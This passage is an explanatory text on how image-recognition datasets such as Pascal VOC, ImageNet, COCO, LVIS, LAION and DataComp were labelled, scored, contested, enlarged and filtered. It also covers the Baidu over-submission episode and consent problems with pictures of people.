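Annotators may accept a plausible mask without noticing its errors. If a detector trained on COCO proposed masks for a new dataset, it would fill in the holes in scissor handles, and any of these errors that annotators missed would train the next model to do the same. Annotators are even more likely to miss an object that the model never proposes, because there is no mask on the screen to correct.

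A model's unchecked labels also add little information beyond what it learned in training. Deng and colleagues trained a model on their corrected labels and used it to label more of COCO's pictures. Training on the enlarged set lowered AP from 45.7 to 45.3 on their largest validation set. After people corrected the labels on those extra pictures, AP rose to 46.5.

The SAM 3 team got better results by having a second model filter the first one's masks. They kept food pictures out of both models' training data, then labelled such pictures in three ways. Raw masks from SAM 3 helped a little, and masks that had passed the automatic checks helped much more. With enough checked masks, the model did about as well as with human-corrected ones, but only when the training also included high-quality data on other subjects. Without that data, the automatic labels did clearly worse, mainly because nobody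 had added the objects that SAM 3 missed.

The automatic checkers were about as accurate as people on average. They scored 77.7% to people's 75% when judging mask quality, and 81.1% to people's 81.8% when checking for missing objects. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of the other human annotators, so a checker that made the same mistake as most people would be marked correct. On unfamiliar kinds of images, the model that checked for missing objects was usually less accurate than people until it had trained on a few thousand human-checked examples of that kind.

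## Scoring models and running a fair competition

Once a dataset is labelled, its builders need a program that scores a model by comparing its answers with the labels. If groups will compete on that score, the organisers also need rules about how entrants may use the test pictures.

### Five guesses per picture

If a picture shows a strawberry and an apple but is labelled only "strawberry", a model that recognises both fruits could be marked wrong if it had to give a single answer. ILSVRC's organisers therefore let models give up to five answers per picture, and counted the picture as correct if any of them matched the label. According to the rules ImageNet (2012) published, the aim was to avoid penalising a model for naming an object that is present but unlabelled.

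Top-5 error is the share of pictures for which none of a model's five answers matches the label. Top-1 error counts only the first answer. If the label is among the five answers for 930 of 1,000 pictures, and is the first answer for 780, the top-5 error is 7% and the top-1 error is 22%.

Allowing five answers also helps a model that is uncertain about a single object. If it can't distinguish a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier, it can list both. A low top-5 error is therefore weak evidence that a model can distinguish similar categories.

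At first the organisers also calculated a hierarchical error, which penalised mistaking one breed of dog for another less than mistaking a dog for a container ship. The penalty depended on how far up the WordNet tree one had to go to find a category that contained both the answer and the label. Russakovsky and colleagues found that top-1, top-5 and hierarchical error all ranked the entrants in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used only top-5 error, the simplest to apply to pictures with one label.

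### Matching boxes to objects

A detector's score depends on which of its boxes count as correct. The usual test is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the detector's box and the labelled box divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a dog's labelled box is 100 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. If the detector's box is also 20 pixels too low, the boxes share 6,400 pixels and cover 13,600, and the IoU falls to 0.47.

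In VOC a box needs an IoU above 0.5, so the first of these boxes counts as correct and the second doesn't. Everingham and colleagues deliberately set the threshold low because the labelled boxes are inexact too. For example, annotators can reasonably disagree about the box for a person with arms and legs spread.

The detector also gives each box a confidence. The scoring program goes through the boxes from most to least confident, matching each one to an object that hasn't already been matched. If a detector puts five boxes on one dog, one counts as correct and the other four as errors. Without this rule, a detector could raise its score by repeatedly reporting the objects it was most confident about.

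### Precision, recall and average precision

Precision is the share of a model's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects it finds. A detector that reports only its most confident boxes usually has high precision and low recall. Reporting more boxes raises recall but tends to lower precision. The VOC organisers didn't want to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed object, so they scored the whole list of detections, ranked by confidence.

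Suppose the test pictures contain four dogs and a detector outputs five boxes. The table shows precision and recall after each box, starting with the most confident.

| Box | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 2 | No | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 3 | Yes | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 4 | Yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 5 | No | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

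Average precision (AP) summarises these figures in one number. Precision rises and falls as the program works through the list, so VOC's program smooths it first. For each level of recall, it takes the highest precision at that level or any higher one. In the example, this gives a precision of 1.00 up to a recall of 0.25, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75. Above that, precision is 0 because the detector never finds the fourth dog.

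Until 2009, the program averaged the smoothed precision at eleven levels of recall: 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. In the example, three of these levels have a precision of 1.00, five have 0.75 and three have 0, so AP is (3 × 1.00 + 5 × 0.75) / 11 = 0.614. From 2010, the program used every point at which recall changes. AP is then the area under the smoothed curve, 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.50 × 0.75 = 0.625. Researchers often multiply AP by 100, which gives 62.5 here.

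The two versions give similar results here, but Everingham and colleagues found the older one too crude to separate models with low AP. For example, if there are 100 dogs, one detector might find one and another nine, with no false detections from either. In the older version, both have a precision of 1.00 at the first of the eleven recall levels, but neither reaches the second level, 0.1, so both get an AP of 1/11, or 9.1%. In the newer version, which uses all points, the first gets 1% and the second gets 9%.

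VOC used AP for classification too, ranking pictures instead of boxes. The share of correct answers would have been a poor measure, because most classes are absent from most pictures. Only 97 of the 4,952 test pictures in the 2007 edition contain sheep, so a model that always answered "no sheep" would be right 98% of the time. In 2006 the organisers had scored classification by the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms, but many entrants scored over 95%, which made them hard to tell apart.

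One weakness of AP is that common classes get higher scores. In 2007 a classifier that gave random confidences would have scored 43.4 for people, who appear in 41% of the test pictures, and 4.4 for bottles, which appear in 4%. The best entrant scored 85.9 for people and 33.1 for bottles. Part of that gap exists because people appear in more pictures, so it doesn't show how much harder bottles are to recognise. The usual overall score, mean average precision, is the plain average of AP over all classes.

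### Stricter thresholds in COCO and looser ones in ILSVRC

With a single threshold of 0.5, a box that barely passes gets the same score as one that fits exactly. COCO's scoring program therefore calculates AP at ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and averages the results. In the example with four dogs, suppose the three correct boxes have IoUs of 0.92, 0.78 and 0.61, in order of confidence.

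| IoU thresholds | Boxes that count as correct | AP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 | 1, 3 and 4 | 62.5 |
| 0.65, 0.70, 0.75 | 1 and 3 | 41.7 |
| 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 | 1 | 25.0 |
| 0.95 | None | 0 |

The average over the ten thresholds is 38.8. COCO's program samples precision at 101 levels of recall, which changes the result slightly. The same five boxes would score 62.5 under VOC's rule, so a COCO score of 40 may come from a better detector than a VOC score of 60. The strict thresholds reward precise boxes, but they also make the score depend more on how accurately the annotators drew their own.

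ILSVRC's organisers loosened the IoU threshold for small objects. If a detector draws a box of 20 by 20 pixels around an object of 10 by 10 pixels, the IoU is 100/400, or 0.25. That fails VOC's test, even though each side of the box is off by only about 5 pixels, the average error of a human annotator according to Russakovsky and colleagues. The same error around an object of 100 by 100 pixels gives an IoU of 10,000/12,100, or 0.83.

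ILSVRC's organisers could have left tiny objects out of the score, as VOC often did with its "difficult" flag, but their categories include nails and ping-pong balls, which are often tiny. For an object of width w and height h, they set the threshold at whichever is smaller, 0.5 or

wh / ((w + 10)(h + 10)).

For the 10 by 10 pixel object, the formula gives 100/(20 × 20) = 0.25, so the detector's box just passes. For a 25 by 25 pixel object, it gives 0.51, so the usual threshold of 0.5 applies. The rule lowered the threshold for 5.5% of the objects in the validation set.

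VOC also had to correct its scoring of segmentation. In 2007 the score for a class was the share of that class's pixels that the model labelled correctly, so a model that labelled every pixel "car" would get a perfect score for cars. From 2008 the organisers used IoU for segmentation as well, dividing the correctly labelled car pixels by all pixels that either the model or the annotators had labelled as car. If cars cover 20% of the pixels, labelling everything "car" now scores 20%.

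The overall winner can depend on how organisers combine results across categories. ILSVRC's detection prize went to the team with the highest AP in the most categories. Up to 2014, this ranked teams in the same order as mean AP. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) lists the same team first by both measures, but the measures ranked two other teams differently. VIST won ten categories with a mean AP of 59.3, while NUS-Qihoo_DPNs won nine with 65.7.

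### Keeping the contest fair

Organisers can release the test pictures with their labels and let entrants score themselves. VOC's organisers did this in 2005, which led to inflated scores. Organisers can also keep both the pictures and the labels secret and run the entrants' software themselves. This is difficult when entries depend on different programming languages and proprietary libraries, and some need a lot of computing power. In later editions of VOC, the organisers released the test pictures without labels, and entrants sent in their models' answers. ILSVRC's organisers copied this method.

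An entrant could still label the test pictures by hand. To prevent this, VOC's organisers relied on people's honesty and the limited time before the deadline. They allowed about three months because slow methods and groups with few computers couldn't work to a very short deadline.

VOC allowed one entry per method, so that teams couldn't submit many versions and have the organisers pick the best. The organisers advised entrants to tune their settings on the validation images and run the finished method once on the test images. They also limited how often anyone could submit results for earlier years. From 2009 each year's images included those of previous years, so a score on an old test set partly revealed how a method would do on the current one.

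After each ILSVRC competition, the organisers kept a server running so researchers could keep testing new models against the hidden labels. Each team could submit twice a week.

Until 2013, ILSVRC entrants could train only on the pictures and labels provided. This rule became harder to apply as researchers began to use models already trained on large collections of unlabelled pictures, since it was unclear whether that counted as using outside data. In 2014 the organisers followed VOC in setting up separate contests with and without outside data.

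Even with these rules, a small lead could come from luck in which pictures are in the test set. ILSVRC's organisers estimated the effect of this luck by bootstrapping. They drew 100,000 pictures at random from the 100,000 in the classification test set, allowing repeats, and calculated each model's error on that draw. They did this at least 20,000 times and found the range that contained 99.9% of the results. The range was 6.40 to 6.92% for GoogLeNet, Google's winning network of 2014, and 7.05 to 7.60% for the runner-up, VGG. These ranges don't overlap, so GoogLeNet's lead was very unlikely to be due to the choice of test pictures.

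### Baidu's extra submissions

Bootstrapping doesn't account for a team that tries many versions on the test set and reports the best. Russakovsky and colleagues wrote that they had never had a problem with researchers abusing the server. Then, in May 2015, the organisers noticed irregular activity by a team from Baidu, the Chinese search company. According to ImageNet, the team used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, including more than 40 in five days in March. The limit of two a week would have allowed fewer than 50 over the whole period.

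The team had reported a top-5 error of 4.58%, which Netimperative described as a significant victory for a relative newcomer. ImageNet's organisers said that the result might not be comparable with other teams' results, because the team could have used test scores to pick the best of many similar models and to decide which methods to develop further.

A rough calculation shows how much the first of these could raise a score. For a model with an error of 4.58%, chance moves the score on 100,000 pictures by about 0.07 percentage points (one standard deviation). If 200 equally good models made unrelated errors, the best scorer would look about 0.18 points better than it was. Similar versions of one model would gain less. Gains this small mattered by 2017, when the top two teams were only 0.23 points apart. The gain from using test scores to guide development is harder to estimate and could have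 been larger.

The organisers asked Baidu not to submit anything to the server or the competition for twelve months. Ren Wu, writing for the team, apologised for the "mistake" of exceeding the weekly limit and acknowledged about 200 submissions. Baidu then held an inquiry and dismissed Wu, the team leader. Stephen Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the inquiry found Wu had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit. Wu told AIwire (2015) that "the allegation of cheating is completely baseless" and that the team hadn't broken any rules. He may have meant that the team didn't intend to cheat, but his claim about the rules is hard to reconcile with his earlier apology.

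### From 28% error to 2%

The table shows the winners of ILSVRC's classification contest among teams that used only the provided training data. The entry counts come from Park and colleagues and cover all tasks in each year.

| Year | Winning team | Top-5 error | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | 35 |
| 2011 | XRCE | 26% | 15 |
| 2012 | SuperVision (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 29 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 81 |
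| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 123 |
| 2015 | MSRA (ResNet) | 3.6% | 157 |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 3.0% | 172 |
| 2017 | WMW (SENet) | 2.3% | 115 |

Changes to the list of categories make the first two results only roughly comparable with the rest, but they can't explain the drop in error in 2012, because the other teams that year did about as well as the 2011 winner. The second-placed team had an error of 26.2%, almost ten points behind SuperVision, and the next two teams were within a point of that.

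SuperVision's network, now known as AlexNet, learned more from the labelled pictures than the earlier winners had. The teams of 2010 and 2011 used hand-designed formulas to describe the edges and textures in small patches of a picture. Their programs combined these descriptions into a long list of numbers, and only the last step, a fairly simple classifier, learned from the labels. AlexNet started from the red, green and blue values of the pixels and learned every step.

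AlexNet is a convolutional neural network. Its first layer slides small grids of adjustable numbers, called filters, across the picture to detect simple patterns such as edges. Because each filter is applied everywhere, the network doesn't have to learn the same pattern separately for each part of the picture. Later layers combine the results into larger patterns. The network had 60 million adjustable numbers, enough to memorise a great deal about its training pictures. To limit this, the team used dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step so that no part relies too much on another.

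Russakovsky and colleagues credit the 2012 winner's lead to the large amount of training data, along with efficient software and graphics processors to run it on. The other entrants that year had the same pictures, so data alone didn't produce the lead. Most of them soon switched to deep convolutional networks, which the great majority of entries used in 2013 and almost all teams used in 2014.

The detection results also improved quickly, with the best mean AP rising from 22.6 in 2013 to 43.9 in 2014 and 73.2 in 2017. Some of the first jump came from extra training data, because the organisers added about 60,000 fully labelled pictures in 2014. Results from a University of Amsterdam team show the separate effects of data and method. The team's 2013 method scored 22.6 with the old training data and 26.3 with the new, a gain of 3.7 points from the added data. Its improved 2014 method scored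 32.0 with the same new data, 5.7 points more than the old method. Adding the classification pictures raised the score by another 3.4 points, to 35.4.

Averages also hide large differences between categories. Russakovsky and colleagues took the best result for each category from any entry between 2012 and 2014. In classification, 121 of the 1,000 categories had no errors, while accuracy in the worst was 59%. In detection, AP ranged from 8.0 to 92.7, with butterflies scoring highest. The hardest categories included thin objects such as flutes and nails, and varied ones such as lamps and backpacks.

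### Comparing models with people

In 2014, two people did ILSVRC's classification task for Russakovsky's team. They used a web page that showed each test picture next to the list of 1,000 categories, with similar categories close together and 13 example pictures for each category. Untrained people found the task extremely hard, so both annotators practised on other pictures first. They took about a minute per picture on average, but pictures of some dog breeds and monkey species took several minutes.

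The first annotator practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 chosen at random from the test set. The annotator's top-5 error was 5.1%, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same 1,500 images.

| | GoogLeNet right | GoogLeNet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator right | 1,352 | 72 |
| Annotator wrong | 46 | 30 |

The team calculated that if the first annotator and GoogLeNet were equally good, a lead this large for the annotator would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The second annotator, who had practised on only 100 pictures, labelled 258 with an error rate of 12.0%, about twice GoogLeNet's 5.8% on the same pictures. So even in 2014, whether a person or the model did better depended on how much the person had practised.

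The two annotators often mislabelled different pictures. They were both wrong on only 2.4% of the 204 pictures that each had labelled, while GoogLeNet's error rate was 4.9%. Two people who could always tell which of them was right would therefore have made fewer errors than GoogLeNet, but nobody tested whether a real pair could do this.

The first annotator and GoogLeNet also made different kinds of error. Apart from overlooking categories on the list, the annotator most often confused closely related ones, such as breeds of dog. This confusion accounted for 28 of the annotator's 76 errors, and seeing too few examples accounted for four more. For instance, if all 13 pictures of a kelpie, an Australian sheepdog, show black dogs, a person may wrongly rule out a brown one. GoogLeNet had learned from hundreds of pictures per category, and only 7 of its 102 errors involved closely related categories.

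GoogLeNet did worse on pictures that most people would find easy. It missed 22 because the object was small or thin, such as an ant on a stem or a quill in someone's hand. The annotator missed none for that reason, probably because people use the rest of the picture to work out what a barely visible object is. Another 13 of GoogLeNet's errors involved photo filters that changed the colours or contrast. Six more involved drawings, statues, toys and other representations of an object, which caused the annotator no errors.

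In 2015 the winning network reached an error rate of 3.6%, well below the first annotator's 5.1%. Descriptions of such networks as "superhuman" usually rest on this comparison. Given a photograph of the kind in ImageNet and a list of 1,000 names, the network included the recorded label in its five guesses more often than a person who had practised on 500 pictures. This ability is useful for telling 120 breeds of dog apart, which few people can do.

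But the figure for people came from a single annotator, who labelled only 1,500 pictures. Given chance alone, this annotator's long-run error could be anywhere between about 4 and 6%. An expert on dogs, or someone who had practised for longer, would probably have done better. The networks could also have gained their overall lead on breeds of dog while still trailing people on small objects, drawings or filtered photographs. The test didn't cover finding every object in a street scene, recognising something that isn't on the list, or learning a new category from 13 examples.

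A network can match a test label that is wrong, so a top-5 error of 2.3% does not mean that it recognises 97.7% of objects correctly. Volkov's team found that about 12% of the validation labels were wrong. If the same is true of the test labels, the 2017 winner must have included the wrong label among its five guesses for at least four-fifths of the mislabelled pictures. Some of these matches were probably sensible second guesses, such as a similar species of snake, but the network may have learned others from mislabelled training pictures.

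### The last competition

*Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (Hu, 2018) reports that the 2017 winner improved on the previous year's result by about 25%. That is about 0.7 percentage points, or some 700 of the 100,000 test pictures. AlexNet's relative improvement over the 2011 winner was about 37%, or almost ten percentage points. By 2017 the classification task had little room left for improvement, and some of the remaining errors were probably due to wrong or ambiguous labels.

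ImageNet's organisers announced in *Beyond ILSVRC* (2017) that the July workshop would mark the last of the competitions and focus on unanswered questions. Low error may explain why they ended the classification contest, but not why they also stopped running the detection contest, in which the best mean AP was still only 73. They handed all the remaining tasks to Kaggle, a website that hosts data competitions, where researchers could keep submitting results (ImageNet, 2017).

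## Enlarging a dataset after its first release

When researchers want more than a dataset's first release contains, its builders or another group can add pictures of the same kind or put new labels on the existing ones. They can also accept unchecked labels, or collect web pictures with the text beside them. Unchecked labels and web text cost far less per picture than checked labels, so the largest collections rely on them.

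### More pictures of the same kind

| Dataset | Year | Pictures | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 2005 | 2,232 | 4 |
| | 2006 | 5,304 | 10 |
| | 2007 | 9,963 | 20 |
| | 2008 | 8,776 | 20 |
| | 2010 | 19,737 | 20 |
| | 2012 | 21,738 | 20 |
| ImageNet | 2009 | 3.2 million | 5,247 |
| | 2014 | 14.2 million | 21,841 |
| COCO | 2014 | 164,062 | 80 |
| | 2017 | About 164,000 | 80 |

Until 2008, VOC's organisers released an entirely new dataset every year, so a higher score could mean either better methods or easier pictures. In 2007 they tried to tell which by also running nine of that year's classification methods on the 2006 test set. Methods that did well on one set tended to do well on the other, but none matched methods trained on the 2006 pictures. Everingham and colleagues saw this as some evidence of overfitting, meaning that methods had adapted to one year's pictures.

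From 2009 the Pascal VOC organisers kept the old pictures and added new ones, so anyone could score a new method on the 2009 test set. Comparisons between years were still not quite fair, because later methods could train on more pictures. The winner of the 2012 segmentation contest scored 4% higher than the 2011 winner, but Everingham and colleagues note that some of the gain may have come from extra training data. In 2012, the contest's last year, the organisers enlarged only the sets for segmentation and for recognising people's actions, and added no pictures for classification or detection.

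ImageNet grew mainly by adding categories. The average number of pictures per synset rose only slightly, from about 610 in 2009 to the 650 that Russakovsky and colleagues report for 2014. At 650 each, the planned 50 million pictures would have required about 77,000 synsets, nearly all of WordNet's 80,000 noun synsets, including those that are hard to illustrate. It would also have taken a huge amount of labelling. If every synset needed 10,000 candidate pictures, as the early ones did, people had already voted on more than 200 million pictures for the 21,841 synsets of 2014.

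COCO's training set grew in 2017 without any new pictures being added to the dataset. The 2014 edition had 82,783 training and 40,504 validation pictures, according to *SPICE* (2016), a paper on scoring captions. For the 2017 edition, the organisers moved most of the validation pictures into the training set, leaving about 118,000 for training and 5,000 for validation. This took almost no work and gave models 43% more training pictures. But a model trained on the 2017 set has seen most of the 2014 validation pictures, so its score on those doesn't show how well it recognises new ones.

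### New labels on old pictures

*Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015) added captions to pictures that already had masks. People wrote five for each training and validation picture, more than 600,000 in all. A program scores a model's caption by comparing its wording with the human ones. People can describe a scene in many ways, so a good caption may share few words with any of the five. For this reason, 5,000 of the test pictures have 40 captions each. COCO's builders also added keypoints, which mark joints such as elbows and knees, and labels for materials and surfaces such as grass and sky.

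New labels are wasted if few people want to work on the task they support. VOC's annotators drew boxes around the heads, hands and feet of 850 people for a "person layout" contest, but the contest never became popular, and in 2012 nobody submitted a complete entry.

In *LVIS* (Large Vocabulary Instance Segmentation), Gupta, Dollár and Girshick set out to relabel COCO's 164,000 pictures with about 2.2 million masks in more than 1,000 categories. An annotator marked one object in a picture and typed its name, choosing from thousands of WordNet synsets rather than a fixed list of 1,000 names. Each later annotator had to mark an object from a new category, until three people had found nothing to add. Annotators marked the obvious objects before the inconspicuous ones. The process ran twice, and a category stayed on a picture only if it turned up both times.

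In the first 5,000 pictures, annotators found 977 categories, half of them with nine or fewer instances. Annotating more pictures would add examples of these categories but also reveal new rare ones, so Gupta and colleagues expected about half of the final categories to have fewer than 20 training instances. They regard this as a useful challenge, since models need to learn from few examples. Relabelling can't remove the shortage, because annotators can only label objects that COCO's pictures already contain.

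### How LVIS scores a detector with most labels missing

Checking 1,000 categories on 164,000 pictures would take 164 million questions, even with one annotator per question. Many of the answers would also be debatable, because long lists contain overlapping categories. A toy deer is both a toy and a deer. If its only label is "toy", a detector that correctly reports a deer loses points.

Gupta and colleagues therefore check each category on only some of the pictures. For "hairbrush", annotators have outlined the hairbrushes in a positive set of pictures and confirmed that a negative set contains none. The scoring program ignores any hairbrush that a detector reports in other pictures. Each set contains at most about 1% of the pictures, which reduces the number of questions from 164 million to about 3.3 million. The toy deer matters only if its picture is in one of the two sets for "deer",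 and annotators have checked every picture in those sets for deer.

Suppose a test set has 5,000 pictures. The positive set for "hairbrush" has 40 pictures with one hairbrush each, and the negative set has 50 pictures. A detector reports one hairbrush in each of 130 pictures. Thirty reports are correct detections in the positive set and one is in the negative set, so precision is 30/31, or 97%, and recall is 30/40, or 75%. The program ignores the other 99 reports because nobody has checked whether they are false alarms or hairbrushes that annotators missed.

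Developers can't exploit this by making the detector report nothing on pictures where a mistake would count, because the organisers don't reveal which test pictures belong to which sets. The detector therefore has to look for every category in every picture. The organisers also publish only the average score over all categories, partly because separate scores would reveal which categories are in the test set.

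When a category has few negative pictures, few false alarms are counted, so scores are slightly too high. When Gupta and colleagues simulated the method on COCO's labels, AP fell by about two points as they raised the limit on negative pictures from 50 to 5,000 per category. This affects all models, so it matters little for comparing them. They also scored three COCO-trained detectors on LVIS's labels for the COCO categories, and mask AP differed from the usual COCO score by at most half a point. This is good evidence that the method works for common objects, but it doesn't test the rare categories that LVIS added.

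In about 9% of cases, annotators hadn't outlined every instance in a positive picture, often because there were too many. The program then doesn't count extra detections as errors, but it still penalises the detector for missing outlined objects.

Open Images, a Google collection, uses the same kind of partial checking. Version 4 has 15 million boxes in 600 categories on 1.9 million pictures, more than ten times as many pictures as LVIS. To reach that size, its builders used classifiers to choose which pictures people would annotate. The objects are strongly concentrated in the middle of the picture, and Gupta and colleagues suspect the partly automatic procedure caused this. A classifier tends to recognise large, central objects most easily, so it would miss many of the cluttered scenes that COCO's founders had worked to collect.

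### Labels that nobody checks

Several people have to work on every label in LVIS. Google avoided this work with JFT-300M by using a program that combines signals from the web to label pictures. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017) describes 300 million pictures with 375 million labels in 18,291 categories, including 5,720 types of vehicle. The program selected the labels that seemed most reliable from over a billion picture-label pairs. About 20% of the selected labels are still noisy, or around 75 million, which is five times the number of pictures in ImageNet.

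Nobody knows how many labels are missing, because nobody has listed everything the pictures show. As with LabelMe, the missing labels make the collection a poor test set. It can still be useful for training, because errors in different directions partly cancel out over millions of examples.

In *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (2018), Facebook's researchers used hashtags as labels, training models on billions of Instagram pictures to predict the hashtags that users had already attached. Many hashtags describe the picture because users want others to find it. But *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (2022) points out that some, such as "#repost", don't describe the picture the way "#cat" does. Users also choose different hashtags for the same thing and leave most objects in a picture unmentioned.

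Hashtag frequencies also roughly follow Zipf's law, so the thousandth most common hashtag appears about a thousandth as often as the most common one. A billion pictures may therefore contain few examples of a rare object.

JFT-300M, its larger successor JFT-3B and the Instagram collections were never made public, so outsiders can't examine their errors or repeat the experiments. The nearest open equivalent is YFCC100M, which has 99 million pictures and a million videos from Flickr, with any text their owners wrote. That text often has little to do with the picture, and when Radford's team at OpenAI selected the usable part, they kept only 15 million pictures.

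### Collecting image-text pairs

Web pages contain far more text about pictures than just hashtags. Much of it is alt-text, a description in the page's code that browsers display if the picture fails to load and that screen readers read aloud to blind people. OpenAI never released the image-text pairs it used to train CLIP. LAION, a non-profit group that relied partly on volunteers, then built an open collection of such pairs.

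Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) built LAION-5B from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their program found pictures with alt-text, identified the language of the text and downloaded the pictures. It discarded texts of fewer than five characters and picture files smaller than 5 kilobytes. About 300 small rented computers worked in parallel, each handling 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. At that rate, 50 billion links would take roughly five months.

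The remaining pairs included advertising, lists of keywords for search engines and text unrelated to the picture. Checking 50 billion pairs by hand at one second each would take about 14 million hours, some 200 times the work that went into COCO. Schuhmann and colleagues instead used CLIP to score how closely each picture matched its text, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. They removed English pairs that scored below 0.28 and other pairs that scored below 0.26. This eliminated about 90% of the pairs and left 5.85 billion, including 2.32 billion in English.

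Alt-text with a high score can still be a poor label. A news photograph's text may give a date and the name of a town, which nobody could work out from the picture. The makers of Conceptual Captions, an earlier open set of 3.3 million pairs, replaced such details with more general words, according to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026). For BASIC, a model trained on 6.6 billion pairs, Google's researchers replaced the text of 5 billion pairs with lists of the objects shown, made with the help of JFT-3B. The model still did well on ImageNet.

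### What the filters remove

*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) is a competition in choosing training pairs. Unlike in most benchmarks, the model and the amount of computing are fixed, and teams vary the training set, usually by filtering a common pool. The organisers assembled this pool, too, from Common Crawl.

| Step | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Distinct links with alt-text, 2014 to 2022 | 88 billion |
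| Links they tried to download | 40 billion |
| Pairs they obtained | 16.8 billion |
| Left after removing sexual or otherwise unsafe material | 13.6 billion |
| Left after removing near copies of test pictures | 13.1 billion |
| Random selection for the pool | 12.8 billion |

The researchers then trained the same model on the whole pool and on filtered parts of it. Each run processed 12.8 billion examples, counting repeats, so a model with a smaller training set went through it several times. One run took 81 hours on 512 graphics processors, so the competition also has three versions that need less computation.

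| Filter | Pairs kept | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average score over 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 billion | 72.3% | 62.1 |
| LAION's method, English only | 1.3 billion | 75.5% | 63.6 |
| Best 30% by CLIP score | 3.8 billion | 76.4% | 65.0 |
| Best 30%, if also similar to ImageNet | 1.4 billion | 79.2% | 66.3 |

The last filter sorted the pictures into 100,000 groups of similar ones and kept the groups closest to ImageNet's training pictures. The best model was trained on the remaining 11% of the pool. This last step added 2.8 points on ImageNet, where selecting similar pictures is bound to help, but only 1.3 on average. LAION's filter gave slightly better results for matching pictures with captions.

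CLIP's own gaps also affect what a CLIP filter keeps. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) audited CLIP filtering on DataComp's pool and found that the filter removed data about under-represented groups at higher rates than data about well-represented ones. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared training on 5 billion English pairs chosen by CLIP with training on 5 billion chosen at random. The model trained on the filtered pairs did better on ImageNet and similar tests but worse at recognising objects and places from around the world. Since both sets were in English and the same size, the filter must have caused the difference. CLIP probably gives low scores to pictures of things that were rare in its own training data, even when the text is accurate.

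Data can also be filtered without a model, by matching texts against search terms. *Nomic Embed Vision* (2024) describes a project that rebuilt CLIP's collection this way, as OpenAI had done, and got better results than with the original data.

### Links that stop working

LAION and DataComp publish links and texts but not the pictures, so each user has to download the pictures themselves. The Nomic team could obtain only 1.5 billion of the 2 billion pairs in a filtered DataComp set. Two groups that train on the same dataset a year apart may therefore use different pictures, and the missing pictures could account for a difference between their models.

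Someone who controls a web address can also replace the picture there with a misleading one. Gadre and colleagues therefore publish a hash for each picture, a short code calculated from the file, so that users can detect and discard any picture that has changed.

### The largest collections in 2025 and 2026

| Collection | Size | Available to outsiders? |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's training set (OpenAI) | 400 million pairs | No |
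| ALIGN (Google) | 1.8 billion pairs | No |
| LAION-5B | 5.85 billion pairs | Yes, as links |
| BASIC (Google) | 6.6 billion pairs | No |
| WebLI (Google) | 10 billion pairs | No |
| DataComp's pool | 12.8 billion pairs | Yes, as links |
| WebLI-100B (Google) | 100 billion pairs | No |

DataComp's 2023 pool still appears to be the largest open collection of image-text pairs. *DanQing* (2026), which introduces a Chinese collection, lists the pool at 12.8 billion pairs and notes that the big open sets are mostly in English. The open Chinese sets it describes are much smaller, with 100 million pairs in Wukong and 250 million pictures in Zero. *From Pixels to Prompts* (May 2026) gives LAION-5B as its example of an open set with billions of pairs, although LAION withdrew the original version in 2023 because of links to illegal pictures.

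The largest closed collection with a published size is WebLI-100B, which Wang and colleagues built at Google DeepMind. They removed harmful pictures and personal information but didn't filter for quality or language. English accounts for 35% of the pages, while Bengali, Hindi, Swahili and four other languages together account for only 0.8%. Companies seldom publish the size of the training sets behind their commercial models, so larger collections may exist.

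Company policy prevented Wang and colleagues from releasing the data. They argue that others could rebuild the collection because it came from public web pages. Another group could probably build a similar dataset with open tools, but it would not contain the same 100 billion pairs because so many links fail.

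## Publishing pictures of people

If a dataset's builders publish the street photograph of the woman with the bicycle and the two dogs, her face will be recognisable, and any label an annotator gives her will be distributed with the picture. The photographer owns the copyright and may have allowed others to reuse the picture, but the woman may not know it exists. Builders need to settle these matters before release because they can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

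### Consent

Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, list six big collections, including ImageNet, Open Images, Tiny Images and JFT-300M. For each collection, they count zero pictures whose subjects had consented. The makers of Tiny Images had noted that 23% of their 79 million pictures, or about 18 million, contain people.

Many dataset builders rely on Creative Commons licences, through which photographers on Flickr and elsewhere let others reuse their work. Prabhu and Birhane call this a fallacy, because such a licence covers only copyright and the photographer can grant it without asking the people in the picture.

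Prabhu and Birhane also showed that people in a dataset without names can still be identifiable. Some of the pictures in ImageNet's swimwear categories appear to have been taken by voyeurs on beaches. They used reverse image search engines and easily found the names of people in such pictures, most of them women. They told the datasets' curators but didn't publish how many people they had identified, to avoid drawing attention to the pictures.

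### ImageNet's person categories

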